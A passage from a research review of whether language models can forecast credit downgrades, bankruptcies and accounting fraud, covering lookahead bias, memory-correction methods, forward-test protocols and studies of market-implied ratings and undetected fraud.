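| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 version | Yes | 58.1 | 54.4 | 78.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | No | 66.1 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 69.2 | 81.8 | 80.0 |

Kelly and colleagues' claim that avoiding lookahead bias reduces performance "very little" is fair for physical reasoning, but their model scored 27 points below Gemma on easy science questions. After extra training to follow instructions, it averaged 31% on a test of simple requirements such as length limits and required keywords, so it would be hard to use for grading companies from AAA to CCC.

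Their trading test used news from 2014 to May 2020 and processed each year's articles with the model from the previous December. They compared these date-limited versions with the final version of the same model, which had trained on text from the whole period. This isolates the effect of later text better than a comparison with Llama does. The date-limited versions did about as well, and one of them earned 11% a year that the returns of its final counterpart couldn't explain. Training on later text shouldn't make results worse, so this suggests that luck or accidental differences between versions can matter as much as lookahead bias.

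A date-limited model can still leak later knowledge if some of its training text is misdated. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a stricter method that dates each document by the latest time it could have been written. It also trains each yearly model and its tokenizer, which splits words into pieces, from scratch. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks for leaks by asking each yearly model to name US presidents. This check would catch a large leak but would probably miss a single later article about a charity's director.

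Success by these models would be more informative than failure. If a model whose training data ends in 1999 gave unusually low grades to Enron and other future frauds but to few honest companies, memory of the scandals couldn't explain the result. If the model failed, it might have been too weak or have read too little about the companies, and we could infer almost nothing about the best models of late 2026. None of these studies compared a date-limited model's judgments with expert ratings.

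### Subtracting the memory

Training a leading model again for every forecast date would cost far too much, so some researchers try to remove its memories while it answers. They adjust its logits, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next word. FINCAD, the method that Li and colleagues propose, calculates these scores twice. One prompt contains the financial data, while the other leaves it out and encourages the model to recall what happened. FINCAD then combines the two:

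adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose a model given the data scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1, which makes "buy" 73% likely if these are the only options. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. With α at 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the two options are equally likely.

To find a good memory prompt, software tries different wordings on up to 200 cases from 2005 to 2015. It keeps the one that best gets the model to recall whether a share rose or fell over the following quarter. FINCAD then sets the strength of the correction, α, by having the model complete a sentence about where the share went after a given date. It compares the model's confidence in "up" or "down" for that date with its confidence for twelve other dates. It subtracts more if the model is unusually confident about the given date and if its confidence varies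 a lot between dates. If the confidence hardly varies, FINCAD treats it as a general opinion of the company and subtracts little of it.

Li and colleagues tested this correction in simulated trading of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, it cut the final value of the portfolios for 2010–2020 by 45% on average. It changed the values for 2025, after the model's cutoff, by only 2%. A good correction should produce this pattern. But for two smaller companies, it lowered the 2025 value by 10% (Pool Corporation) and raised it by 10% (Boston Beer), even though the model had no memory of 2025 to remove.

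The correction also brought the backtest's ranking of eleven models closer to their ranking in 2025, raising the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.85. Masking names lowered the correlation to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. With eleven models, one fund and one year of later results, the correction's improvement could easily be luck, but the two simpler methods clearly didn't help here.

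FINCAD is badly suited to scandals because it leaves in place any opinion that stays the same across dates. A model trained on text about Enron's 2001 collapse may be as negative about the company "as of 1998" as it is "as of 2000", and FINCAD would not remove that bias. The method also needs the model's word scores, so it can't be used with services that return only text. Li and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

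Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones. One small model trains on text to forget, such as news after 2010, and the other on text to retain:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (retain model's score − forget model's score)

A word loses points if the forget model favors it more than the retain model does. Another version of the method bans the words for which this difference is largest.

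Merchant and Levy tested both versions on 41 large mergers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorized, such as Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. They set the date in the prompt to the end of the year before each deal and asked which companies the buyer might consider. With the correction, Gemma named the real target significantly less often. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.9 to 77.6 with the first version and to 75.1 with the word ban.

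But a good analyst might have guessed some of these mergers in advance, so the ideal correction would reduce correct answers only to the rate of an equally able model that had never read about them. Merchant and Levy had a retrained model for comparison on a general test of forgetting, but not for the mergers. Their correction may therefore have removed some legitimate predictive ability as well as knowledge of what happened.

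A scandal test would add another difficulty, because the researcher has to choose what the model should forget. If the forget model trains only on companies that had scandals, the correction will change the large model's judgments of those companies in particular, and the researcher's knowledge of the outcomes will affect the test. The forget model therefore also needs to train on companies without scandals, with a similar amount of later text about each company.

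### Discarding the memorized cases

A simpler approach would be to detect which forecasts rely on memory and drop them. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MemGuard-Alpha* with membership inference, which scores how likely a text is to have been in a model's training data based on how easily the model predicts its words. They ran 42,800 short prompts about 50 large American companies through seven models with training cutoffs between October 2019 and March 2024. For each date, they checked whether the scores could identify the models whose training period included it.

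When Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's usual score, the method did about as well as guessing, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54. Without that adjustment, the AUC was as high as 0.99, but the scores mostly reflected which model was being tested, because some models predict almost any text better than others do. A combined score that included the distance to each model's cutoff reached an AUC of 1.0, but only because the cutoff also defined the right answer.

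The effect of filtering on trading performance is uncertain. The unfiltered average of the seven models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.22. The two best filters reached 0.30 and 0.37, but leaving out the weakest model gave 0.38. Roy and colleagues had 277 trading dates and estimate that they would have needed about 862 to detect a difference of the size they observed. They withdrew the trading results reported in their first version, including a Sharpe ratio of 4.11, partly because they had deducted trading costs from the competing strategies' returns but not from their own.

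The largest of these models had only 7 billion parameters, and detection might work better on larger models, which tend to memorize more. The failure also doesn't apply to the recall test, in which Gao and colleagues ask the model for the outcome itself instead of measuring how familiar a text looks to it.

### Events after the cutoff

The most reliable remedy is to test a model on events that happened after its training. Developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, starting from the model's release date. Even then, a developer can add later facts through the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the prompt for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, measures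 when models' financial knowledge ends.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline creates another problem, because nobody can yet confirm that an event won't happen in the time left. If a model estimates in June 2026 which charities will have a scandal by June 2027, and a researcher checks in December 2026, the only settled cases are charities where a scandal has already broken. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published collection were trivial for a similar reason. They advise using only questions for which the researcher could verify every possible answer by the scoring date.

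This leaves short test windows. A model released six months ago has no completed twelve-month forecasts, and the first to be completed may all come from a calm year with few downgrades. Rare outcomes require longer windows. In the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling of fraud risk from a base rate of 1% a year required about 8,600 company-years, so a test with 3,000 companies would need nearly three years.

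### A protocol for a forward test

Paleka and colleagues call forward tests the gold standard. For the gap, such a test could work as follows:

1. Choose the organizations by a rule, such as every company that S&P rates BBB on 4 January 2027. Picking the ones that seem interesting makes the base rate meaningless.
2. Freeze the exact model version, prompt, settings and search tools. Run the prompt several times per organization and average the scores to reduce chance variation.
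3. Save the expert ratings as they stand that day, along with rating outlooks, market prices and every page the model retrieves. A later download may contain revised ratings, and the retrieved pages show whether the model had read the rating.
4. Fix the outcomes, deadlines, threshold for a flag and planned regression. Name the source that will settle each outcome, such as S&P's announcements for downgrades and regulators' published cases for fraud.
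5. Record every judgment with a timestamp, including those on organizations the model doesn't flag. Deposit the file with a third party or publish its hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone edits the file.
6. When a deadline passes, publish all the judgments and score them, including the false alarms.

Starting a new round of forecasts every quarter would spread them over good and bad years. The rounds would overlap, so four rounds in one year would provide much less evidence than four rounds in separate years.

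Scandals can take years to surface. Enron, for example, misreported its earnings for several years before it went bankrupt in December 2001. In that time, a developer may retire the model being tested. The recorded forecasts would still count, but nobody could check whether a different prompt would have given the same answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by including a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. A long test also produces results about an outdated model. A five-year test that began with GPT-4 in 2023, for instance, will not finish until 2028. Giving each new model the same list of organizations helps, although researchers still have to wait for the outcomes of each model's forecasts.

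Publishing a flag can also change what happens. Donors might abandon a flagged charity, and the lost income could cause the predicted failure. Journalists might investigate flagged charities and find misconduct, while similar misconduct at other charities stays hidden. Or a board might read the warning and fix the problem, so the test would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

Keeping the flags secret until the deadline, with only the hash public, avoids these effects. But if the model finds credible evidence of abuse, three years of silence would be very hard to justify. The researcher should therefore state in the plan when they will alert someone, and should report those cases separately in the analysis. For less urgent flags, the researcher could publish a random half immediately and keep the rest sealed. If scandals then emerge more often in the published half, the difference estimates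 how much publication contributed.

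## Credit downgrades and bankruptcies

Credit ratings offer the closest precedent for testing whether disagreements with expert raters predict later events, although the disagreements came from investors instead of a language model. *Market-implied ratings and their divergence from credit ratings* (Hasan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared Moody's ratings of 1,898 American companies with the ratings that market prices implied between 2002 and 2014, and tested whether companies that investors rated lower than Moody's did were more likely to default.

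Moody's turns bond prices into ratings by working out the typical spread, or extra interest, that investors demand on bonds in each of its grades. A company's bond-implied rating is the grade whose typical spread matches the spread on the company's bonds. Moody's uses the same method for credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. For shares, it uses a default probability estimated from the share price and the company's debts. Suppose Moody's rates a company Aa3, but insuring its debt costs as much as insuring the debt of a typical Aaa company. Its market-implied rating is then three steps above its Moody's rating. Hasan and colleagues define the gap as the Moody's rating minus the market-implied rating, so a positive gap means that investors are more pessimistic than Moody's.

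One example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure deepened the 2008 financial crisis. Early that year Moody's rated it A1, while the prices of its bonds, shares and credit default swaps implied ratings of about Baa2, Baa3 and Ba1, four, five and six steps lower. Moody's cut its rating by one step in July and by another ten on 15 September, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

However, gaps this large were fairly common. The share-implied rating was at least four steps below Moody's in 13.7% of company-months, and the bond-implied and swap-implied ratings were that far below in about 5%. The sample contains only 155 defaults in 151,721 company-months. An investor who sold every company with a gap like Lehman's would have sold many that did not default.

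### What the gap adds to the rating

The main regression predicts whether a company defaults in a given month from its gap and its Moody's rating six months earlier. It also controls for debt, profitability, dividends, interest coverage, size, industry and year. For bonds, the gap has a coefficient of 0.73 (standard error 0.12) and Moody's rating has one of −0.85. Because the gap contains Moody's rating, the two terms can be rewritten as separate effects of the two ratings, as in the incremental regression:

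0.73 × (Moody's − bond-implied) − 0.85 × Moody's = −0.73 × bond-implied − 0.12 × Moody's

Among companies with the same Moody's rating, a bond-implied rating one step lower therefore multiplies the odds of default by e^0.73, or about 2.1. Among companies with the same bond-implied rating, a Moody's rating one step lower multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. The table gives these multipliers for all three markets, using ratings from six months and three years before the month in question.

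| Market | Market-implied rating one step lower, 6 months | Market-implied rating one step lower, 3 years | Moody's rating one step lower, 6 months | Moody's rating one step lower, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 2.07 | 1.44 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Shares | 1.83 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Swaps | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 0.95 |

All three market-implied ratings added information about defaults six months ahead. Moody's rating mattered about as much as the swap-implied rating at six months, but at three years it added next to nothing to any of the three. Each row covers a different set of companies, so comparisons between rows are rough. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the gaps outperform Moody's ratings over three years, which seems fair for bonds and swaps. They also call the share gap significant at three years, but its coefficient in their table is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.10,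 which could easily be chance.

The average company in the sample had a 0.1% chance of defaulting in any month, so a gap one step wider might raise that to only 0.2%. By the study's measure, bond-implied ratings gave false warnings 12.7% of the time and share-implied ratings 13.9%, compared with 8.8% for Moody's. Swap-implied ratings gave false warnings just 4.7% of the time but missed slightly more defaults than Moody's did.

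The regression also leaves out Moody's outlooks and watch list. Moody's had a negative outlook or watch in place in 15.5% of company-months, so part of the gap's added predictive power may come from warnings Moody's had already published.

### Obscure companies and bad years

Hasan and colleagues had only 155 defaults, too few to compare many kinds of company or period. For those comparisons they used a probability of default estimated from share prices and accounts instead of actual defaults. This is a much weaker test of the share gap, because the share-implied rating comes from a similar estimate and the gap is therefore partly predicting its own later value.

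With that reservation, gaps were more informative about companies that few analysts follow. For a company with no analysts, a share gap one step wider was associated with an estimated default probability 3.3 percentage points higher six months later. For a company with nine analysts, the difference was about 1.3 points. If the same holds for language models, their disagreements with raters would be most informative about companies with few analysts, though a model has probably read the least about those companies.

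Gaps were also more informative during the financial crisis. Between July 2007 and December 2008, a share gap one step wider was associated with a later default probability 3.6 points higher, compared with 1.1 points in the rest of the sample. A study of language models that covers only calm years could therefore underestimate how informative their disagreements with raters would be in a recession.

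The gaps became less informative after July 2010, when the Dodd–Frank Act tightened American regulation of rating agencies. The effect of a one-step gap fell from 2.8 points to 1.5 for bonds, from 2.1 to 0.6 for shares and from 2.4 to 0.3 for swaps. Hasan and colleagues think the agencies improved their ratings under pressure, so the market had less information to add.

That explanation is plausible, but the return of calmer markets could account for part of the decline, because the period before the law includes the crisis, when the gaps were most informative. Earlier research on the ratings themselves is divided. Hasan and colleagues cite deHaan, who found that ratings became more accurate and timely after the crisis, and Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, who found no evidence that the law had this effect.

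### When Moody's followed the market

Since 2002, Moody's has given its analysts market-implied ratings to show them where investors disagree with them. The agency says it does not use these ratings as an input into its decisions, but large gaps were often followed by a warning from Moody's. A company whose bond-implied rating was one step below its actual rating had 1.9 times the odds of having a negative outlook or watch six months later, compared with a company without such a gap. With a gap of four steps or more, the odds were 4.7 times as high. When all three market-implied ratings were below Moody's, the odds were 4.9 times as high, compared with 1.8 times when only one was.

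A share-implied rating below Moody's normally went with odds of a warning 2.2 times as high, but only 1.1 times as high if the bonds or swaps implied a rating above Moody's. Gaps that had recently changed direction were also less likely to go with a warning. For bonds, the odds were then 1.7 times as high instead of 2.5.

Hasan and colleagues interpret this as Moody's being cautious by ignoring noisy prices and acting on consistent ones. But consistent gaps are more likely to reflect real problems, and Moody's analysts may have found the same problems in the accounts. The timing is also uncertain, because the outcome seems to be whether a company had a negative outlook or watch in a given month, even if Moody's had issued it long before. Some investors may therefore have marked the company down in response to Moody's warning, rather than Moody's responding to them.

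A test of language models should distinguish disagreements with expert raters that persist over several quarters from those that appear only once.

### Companies that recovered after a warning

A warning can be right and still look wrong. Hasan and colleagues define a strong warning as a quarter in which all three market-implied ratings were at least two steps below Moody's, with no reversal in the previous year. By their count, Moody's downgraded the company within a year after 1,908 such quarters and did not after 2,770. As forecasts of a downgrade, 59% of the strong warnings were false alarms. (The counts may rest on a looser definition than the stated one. They make up 10.4% of all company-quarters, but all three market-implied ratings were below Moody's in only 5.3% of company-months.)

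Companies that avoided a downgrade became financially healthier after the warning. Their average return on assets rose from −0.04% a quarter in the year before the warning to 0.19% in the year after. Short-term debt fell from 17.8% to 16.9% of total debt, and their estimated probability of default fell from 26.6% to 18.4%. Hasan and colleagues compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that had the same Moody's rating but received no warning. Those companies' profitability hardly changed, and their estimated probability of default fell only from 12.3% to 11.1%.

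Hasan and colleagues conclude that managers noticed the market's warning and fixed problems at their companies. The comparison is poor evidence for this because its warned group included only companies that avoided a downgrade, and companies that recover for any reason, including luck, are more likely to avoid one. Among the warned companies that Moody's did downgrade, profits fell and estimated default risk rose. During the crisis, the estimated probability of default rose from 23% to 44% even for warned companies that avoided a downgrade, about the same increase as for the comparison companies.

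Still, some managers surely react when their shares fall or their borrowing costs rise, and this can distort a test. Suppose 100 companies each have a 40% chance of a downgrade if their managers change nothing. If half the companies then cut dividends and repay debt, reducing their risk to 10%, the expected number of downgrades falls from 40 to 25. A forecast of 40% that was correct when it was made would then look too high.

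A researcher could use the same argument to excuse almost any false alarm, so its use should be limited in advance, for example by listing the signs of a rescue before the test begins. These might include a dividend cut, an emergency share issue or the sale of a division. If the model's warnings were sound, these signs should be more common among the flagged companies than among other companies with the same rating. An investor who lends to the company may still prefer a forecast that allows for the rescue, because a lender cares whether the company eventually repays.

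### What bond investors hold

In *Upgrading Credit Pricing and Risk Assessment through Embeddings*, Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to look for early warnings in records of investors' bond holdings from 2002 to 2022. This is the study that Chicago Booth summarized. Its result is based on those holdings, not on a language model's opinion of a company.

For each quarter, the researchers started with a table of which investors held which companies' bonds. They used principal component analysis, which summarizes the main patterns in a table, to reduce each company's row to 64 numbers. Companies with similar investors get similar numbers. They then combined the 64 numbers into the single score that best explained the spreads on the companies' bonds. The typical insurer, whose regulators require more capital for risky bonds, held bonds from companies with safer scores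 than the typical mutual fund did.

Gabaix and colleagues tested whether the score could predict trouble at companies with investment-grade ratings by adding information to a forecast step by step. The table gives the pseudo-R², which measures how much each set of information improves on a forecast that gives every company the same probability. Distance to default is a standard measure of how far the value of a company's assets exceeds its debts, relative to how much that value fluctuates.

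| Information used | Fall to junk within 1 year | Default within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rating category and watch list | 16% | 3% |
| Adding distance to default | 24% | 13% |
| Adding distance to default and spread | 27% | 14% |
| Adding distance to default and holdings score | 26% | 14% |
| Adding all three | 28% | 14% |

The holdings score raised the figure for falls to junk from 24% to 26%. Once the forecast included the publicly available spread, the score added only about one point, which is statistically significant but small next to the eight points from distance to default. The score's relation to defaults was barely significant and disappeared when the spread was included. Gabaix and colleagues describe the evidence on downgrades and defaults as "only suggestive", mainly because 20 years is a short time to observe rare events.

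Even the small contribution to predicting falls to junk may overstate what the raters missed. The regression groups ratings into broad categories, so it treats BBB+, BBB and BBB− as the same, although a company at BBB− is one step from junk and a company at BBB+ is three steps away. Many investors choose bonds with this difference in mind, so the holdings score could improve the forecast just by recovering the plus or minus that the agency had already published. Chicago Booth's statement that the method captured risks that traditional methods missed is too strong for this test.

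Gabaix and colleagues also used the score, together with the existing ratings, to re-rank all the bonds while keeping the number in each category the same. About 39% of the bonds changed category. The agencies had rated 42% of the bonds BBB, and the re-ranking moved roughly a quarter of these up and one in fourteen down. These differences are gaps in the sense used here, measured on the agencies' own scale. The paper uses them to recalculate how much capital insurers would need, but it doesn't test whether the bonds that moved down were more likely to be downgraded or to default.

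### A language model's forecasts of S&P downgrades

*Anonymization and Information Loss* used GPT-4o-mini to score 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024 for the chance of a downgrade within twelve months. The calls came from companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, excluding utilities and financial firms. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so the model couldn't have memorized the downgrades.

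Companies with a score one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Without controls for the companies' finances, the figure was 7.7 points, so about a fifth of the relation reflected information already in the accounts or share price. Two other OpenAI models of the period gave similar results, 5.8 points for GPT-4o and 7.0 for o3-mini, which works through a problem step by step before it answers.

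The regressions leave out the company's current rating, so these results don't show that GPT-4o-mini detected anything S&P had missed. If S&P downgrades low-rated companies more often, a model that merely reproduces S&P's current ratings will also predict downgrades.

The published regressions don't measure how much of the relation this explains. Comparing companies with the same rating and outlook could show that.

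### Original and masked transcripts

The study's main purpose was to test how masking affects forecasts. The researchers masked each transcript in two ways. In the first, a program replaced names, numbers, dates and places with labels such as "ORG_1". The second was entity neutering, the rewriting method described earlier, using GPT-4o-mini for at most three rounds. The model could still name the company in 67% of the transcripts after the first method and 9% after the second.

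Both kinds of masking weakened the forecasts. A one-standard-deviation difference in the score went with a difference of 4.7 points for the first method and 4.9 for the second, compared with 6.1 for the original text. When a regression included scores from both the original and a masked transcript, the masked score added no detectable predictive power. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so the downgrades can't have been in its training data, and the original text did better because masking removed useful information.

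The researchers give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a struggling retailer, this might signal approaching bankruptcy, while at a profitable technology company it might mean managers are controlling costs. In the masked version of both announcements, "FIRM_1" will lay off "NUMBER_1" employees.

They then restored one type of detail at a time. Keeping the numbers and dates raised the effect from 4.7 points to 5.8, as did keeping the names of people and organizations. Place names made little difference. A company's name might help because the model associates it with the company's credit rating, though the study didn't test this. That can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers and dates helped just as much with the names hidden.

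To see how the model's reasoning changed, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's own rating method, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote a supporting passage for each score. After the first kind of masking, the model cited the same passage about competitive position as before in only 34% of cases. Its risk scores for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity also rose by three to four points on a 100-point scale. The researchers attribute about 40% of the lost predictive power to changes in the evidence the model cited and about 60% to different readings of the same passages.

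The information lost by masking documents is a serious problem for testing whether a model's disagreements with S&P predict downgrades. If they don't, masking may be the reason. A positive result would be more convincing, since it would have come despite the lost information.

The study also checked for lookahead bias by adding calls from the year before the cutoff. Memorized outcomes would have made the effect larger in that year, but it was 0.5 points smaller, a difference well within chance (t = −0.31). Because many of the twelve-month outcomes fell after the cutoff and could not have been memorized, the study repeated the check with downgrades within three months. It again found no sign of memorization.

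The check is reassuring but not very precise. Within its margin of error, memory could have added nearly 3 points to the 6.1. The check also covers only November 2022 to October 2023, and work by Gao, Jiang and Yan suggests that a model's memory is weakest for the last year before its cutoff. Memory could inflate the results of a backtest on downgrades from 2010 far more.

### Bankruptcy

*Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text of annual reports improves bankruptcy forecasts based on accounting figures. The sample contains 40,475 reports that American public companies filed for fiscal years 2010 to 2021. Only 128 of these, or 0.3%, were followed by a recorded bankruptcy within a year.

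The text score comes from a dictionary, a fixed list of terms, rather than a language model. The terms cover five kinds of trouble: shortages of cash and funding, problems with debt and refinancing, worsening operations, restructuring and legal distress, and a fragile business. Zhang and colleagues based these categories on bank regulators' guidance about credit risk. They applied the dictionary to the parts of each report that describe the business, its risks and the managers' view of its finances.

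Zhang and colleagues compared two bankruptcy forecasts on reports not used to fit them. The first used company size, debt, liquidity, profitability and operating cash flow, and had an AUC of 0.832. The second added the text score and had an AUC of 0.902. The share of all bankruptcies that fell in the tenth of reports ranked riskiest rose from 44.1% to 64.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement also appeared in a test on later years.

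This is a large gain for such a simple method, but it rests on few cases. The two percentages match 15 and 22 out of 34 bankruptcies, so the text score probably caught about seven more. Most flags were still false alarms, since at the sample's base rate only about 2% of the reports in the riskiest tenth would precede a bankruptcy within a year, compared with 1.4% without the text score.

Zhang and colleagues chose 15 industry groups because they had meaningful numbers of bankruptcies, so the results may not apply to other industries. Their bankruptcy records come from a database of large public companies, so they probably counted any small company in the sample that went bankrupt as a survivor.

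The study also includes no expert ratings. The text score improved on five accounting figures, but a credit analyst reads the same annual reports and would be unlikely to miss a warning that the company may run out of cash. Share and bond prices would probably reflect such a warning too. The result is more useful as a benchmark for language models. If a list of words can improve the forecast this much, researchers who claim that a language model has special insight into annual reports should first show that it does better than the list.

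Language models have done less well against conventional methods on financial figures. A November 2025 paper, *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on more than a million company records from Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. XGBoost and CatBoost, two methods that combine many small decision trees, predicted bankruptcy better at every horizon, and the language model's probabilities were unreliable. This is consistent with the result from annual reports, because the gain there came from adding text to the figures.

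An earlier comparison using both figures and text, *Forecasting Credit Ratings* (Drinkall and colleagues, 2024), found that the language models of the time were good at extracting information from text but forecast ratings less accurately than an XGBoost model. The XGBoost model combined company accounts, economic data and numerical summaries of the text. Llama 3.3 and the models of 2024 are far behind those of late 2026, so neither failure shows what a current model can do. Both are still good reasons to include a conventional model, trained on the same accounts, in any new test.

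## Revelations of accounting fraud

Accounting fraud enters the data only when somebody catches it, whereas a bankruptcy appears in court records whether or not anyone was looking for it. A test therefore counts a correct warning as a false alarm if nobody catches the fraud. How often this happens depends on how much fraud goes uncaught, which seems impossible to measure.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, and all of them came under suspicion when the Enron scandal broke that autumn. They had to hire new auditors, who didn't want to be blamed for earlier misconduct, while journalists and investors searched for similar fraud. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other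 companies, the extra misconduct found among them would normally have stayed hidden.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred it. Their estimate is a simple ratio:

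detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, their totals imply that 51 of the former clients (14.4%) and 117 of the other companies (4.9%) had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about a third of such errors come to light in normal times. The table gives the result for each kind of misconduct. Class actions here are lawsuits in which shareholders jointly claim that a company misled them. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator.

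| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud revealed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts (restatements) | 168 | 34% |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The clients did not look significantly worse on any of eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, there was again no statistically significant difference between them and other companies in how many were caught. However, the ratio for class actions was still 0.63, which shows how imprecise these estimates are.

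The method also assumes that all the fraud at Andersen's former clients came out, which is almost certainly false. A new auditor might find invented revenue but would be unlikely to find price fixing, the misconduct behind a shareholder lawsuit against the auction house Sotheby's. The true detection rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table, especially for class actions and SEC releases. So Dyck and colleagues base their best estimate on the other two measures, which together give a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

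They then estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing this by the detection rate of 33% gives about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. But the 3.4% covers only class actions, while the 33% comes mostly from restatements, which need not involve fraud. Using the 47% detection rate for class actions instead gives 7%.

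These are also allegations that companies settled, so no court established intent, and the data are two decades old. Still, all four measures imply that roughly half or more of misconduct goes undetected. Dyck and colleagues also cite a lower detection rate of 6%, which Zakolyukina estimated for accounting manipulation, a much broader category.

### What hidden fraud does to a model's score

Uncaught fraud can make a model's measured precision lower than its true precision. In a hypothetical sample of 3,000 companies, 300 are committing fraud and 100 of those will eventually be caught. A model flags 200 companies, of which 120 are fraudulent, so its true precision is 60%. If the flagged frauds are as likely to be caught as the others, 40 will be. The researcher will then count 40 successes and 160 false alarms, a precision of 20%, although 80 of the supposed false alarms are uncaught frauds.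 Even a model that flagged all 300 frauds and no other companies would have a measured precision of only 33%.

Hidden fraud distorts other measures much less than it distorts precision. The model flagged 120 of the 300 frauds and 40 of the 100 exposed ones, so its recall is 40% either way. Its flagged companies are six times as likely as the average company to be fraudulent (60% against 10%) and also six times as likely to be exposed (20% against 3.3%). AUC hardly changes (a true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.78) because hidden frauds make up only about 7% of the companies counted as honest. A low precision figure is therefore unreliable when most fraud stays hidden, but hidden fraud would explain little of a model's failure to rank exposed frauds above other companies.

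Frauds are more likely to be exposed at some companies than at others, which the calculation above leaves out. If the 120 frauds that the model flagged are at famous companies and half of them are exposed, the measured precision is 30%. If they are at obscure companies and only one in six is exposed, it is 10%, though the model is just as good at spotting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the detection rate by class actions was 29% among companies with assets below $750 million and 47% among larger ones, probably because small companies have less money for lawyers to pursue. If language models, like market prices, add the most information at companies that few analysts follow, their most useful disagreements with raters will be at companies where a fraud that would confirm them is least likely to be exposed.

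### Labels that arrive late

Frauds also last for years and come to light even later. In the data that Dyck and colleagues used, the average case covers about two company-years if it led to a class action and three if it led to an SEC release. This creates data leakage that can affect any statistical method, regardless of what a language model has memorized.

Even when a model is trained on earlier annual reports and tested on later ones, its training labels can contain information from after the test period. Suppose a company falsifies its accounts from 2014 to 2017 and is exposed in 2019. In 2024 a researcher trains a model on annual reports up to 2015 and tests it on those for 2016 and 2017. The training data label the company's 2014 and 2015 reports as fraudulent, which nobody could have known until 2019. A training set built at the end of 2015 would have labeled them honest. The test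 data include the same company, with much the same business, auditor and stock phrases, so the model can get the right answer by recognizing the company, without having learned to detect fraud.

Keeping each company entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set prevents this recognition, but the model can still learn from labels that didn't exist on the supposed forecast date. Some kinds of fraud were unknown when they took place. Before research published in 2005, few people understood that executives were backdating their stock options to days when the share price was low. A model trained on later labels could flag signs of backdating in reports from 2000, when investigators didn't know to look for them. Training only on cases that were public on the forecast date would prevent this, but it leaves fewer frauds to learn from.

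Most frauds in the newest reports haven't come out yet, so the test treats the companies responsible as honest. A researcher has to wait a few years before scoring those reports, or accept that some apparent false alarms will later turn out to be correct.

### Models that read the filings

Most research on text and fraud has used annual reports, especially the section in which managers discuss the year's results. In *Accounting fraud detection using contextual language learning* (2024), Bhattacharya and Mickovic trained BERT, an early language model that classifies text but doesn't write it, on this section of American reports. It beat an earlier text-based method by 15% and a method based on accounting figures by 12%. Investigators who checked the same number of companies with each method would find five times as many fraudulent company-years with BERT as with the earlier text method, and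 three times as many as with the accounting method.

A fraud that lasts three years counts three times in those multiples, so a model that recognizes one dishonest company's writing style can be credited with several successes. In *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?*, Amin and Aßenmacher (2025) have since released an open data set of the same kind of text, which should make it easier to check how much such results depend on how the data are split into training and test sets.

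BERT needed examples of fraud to learn from, but newer models can give an opinion without any. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on Japanese annual reports. To find cases of fraud, the researchers collected 6,712 amended reports and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the companies' stated reasons for the amendments. It classified 668 as related to fraud, and fewer than 5% of these looked wrong when the researchers checked them by hand. For comparison, they drew one report each from 700 randomly chosen companies. Processing errors reduced the total to 1,089 reports. They kept 224 of these for testing, and no company had reports in both the test set and the remainder.

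The table shows the AUC for some of the models. The language models were given no examples, while the three conventional methods were trained on 865 labeled reports. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees.

| Method | Key figures only | All financial tables | Tables and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
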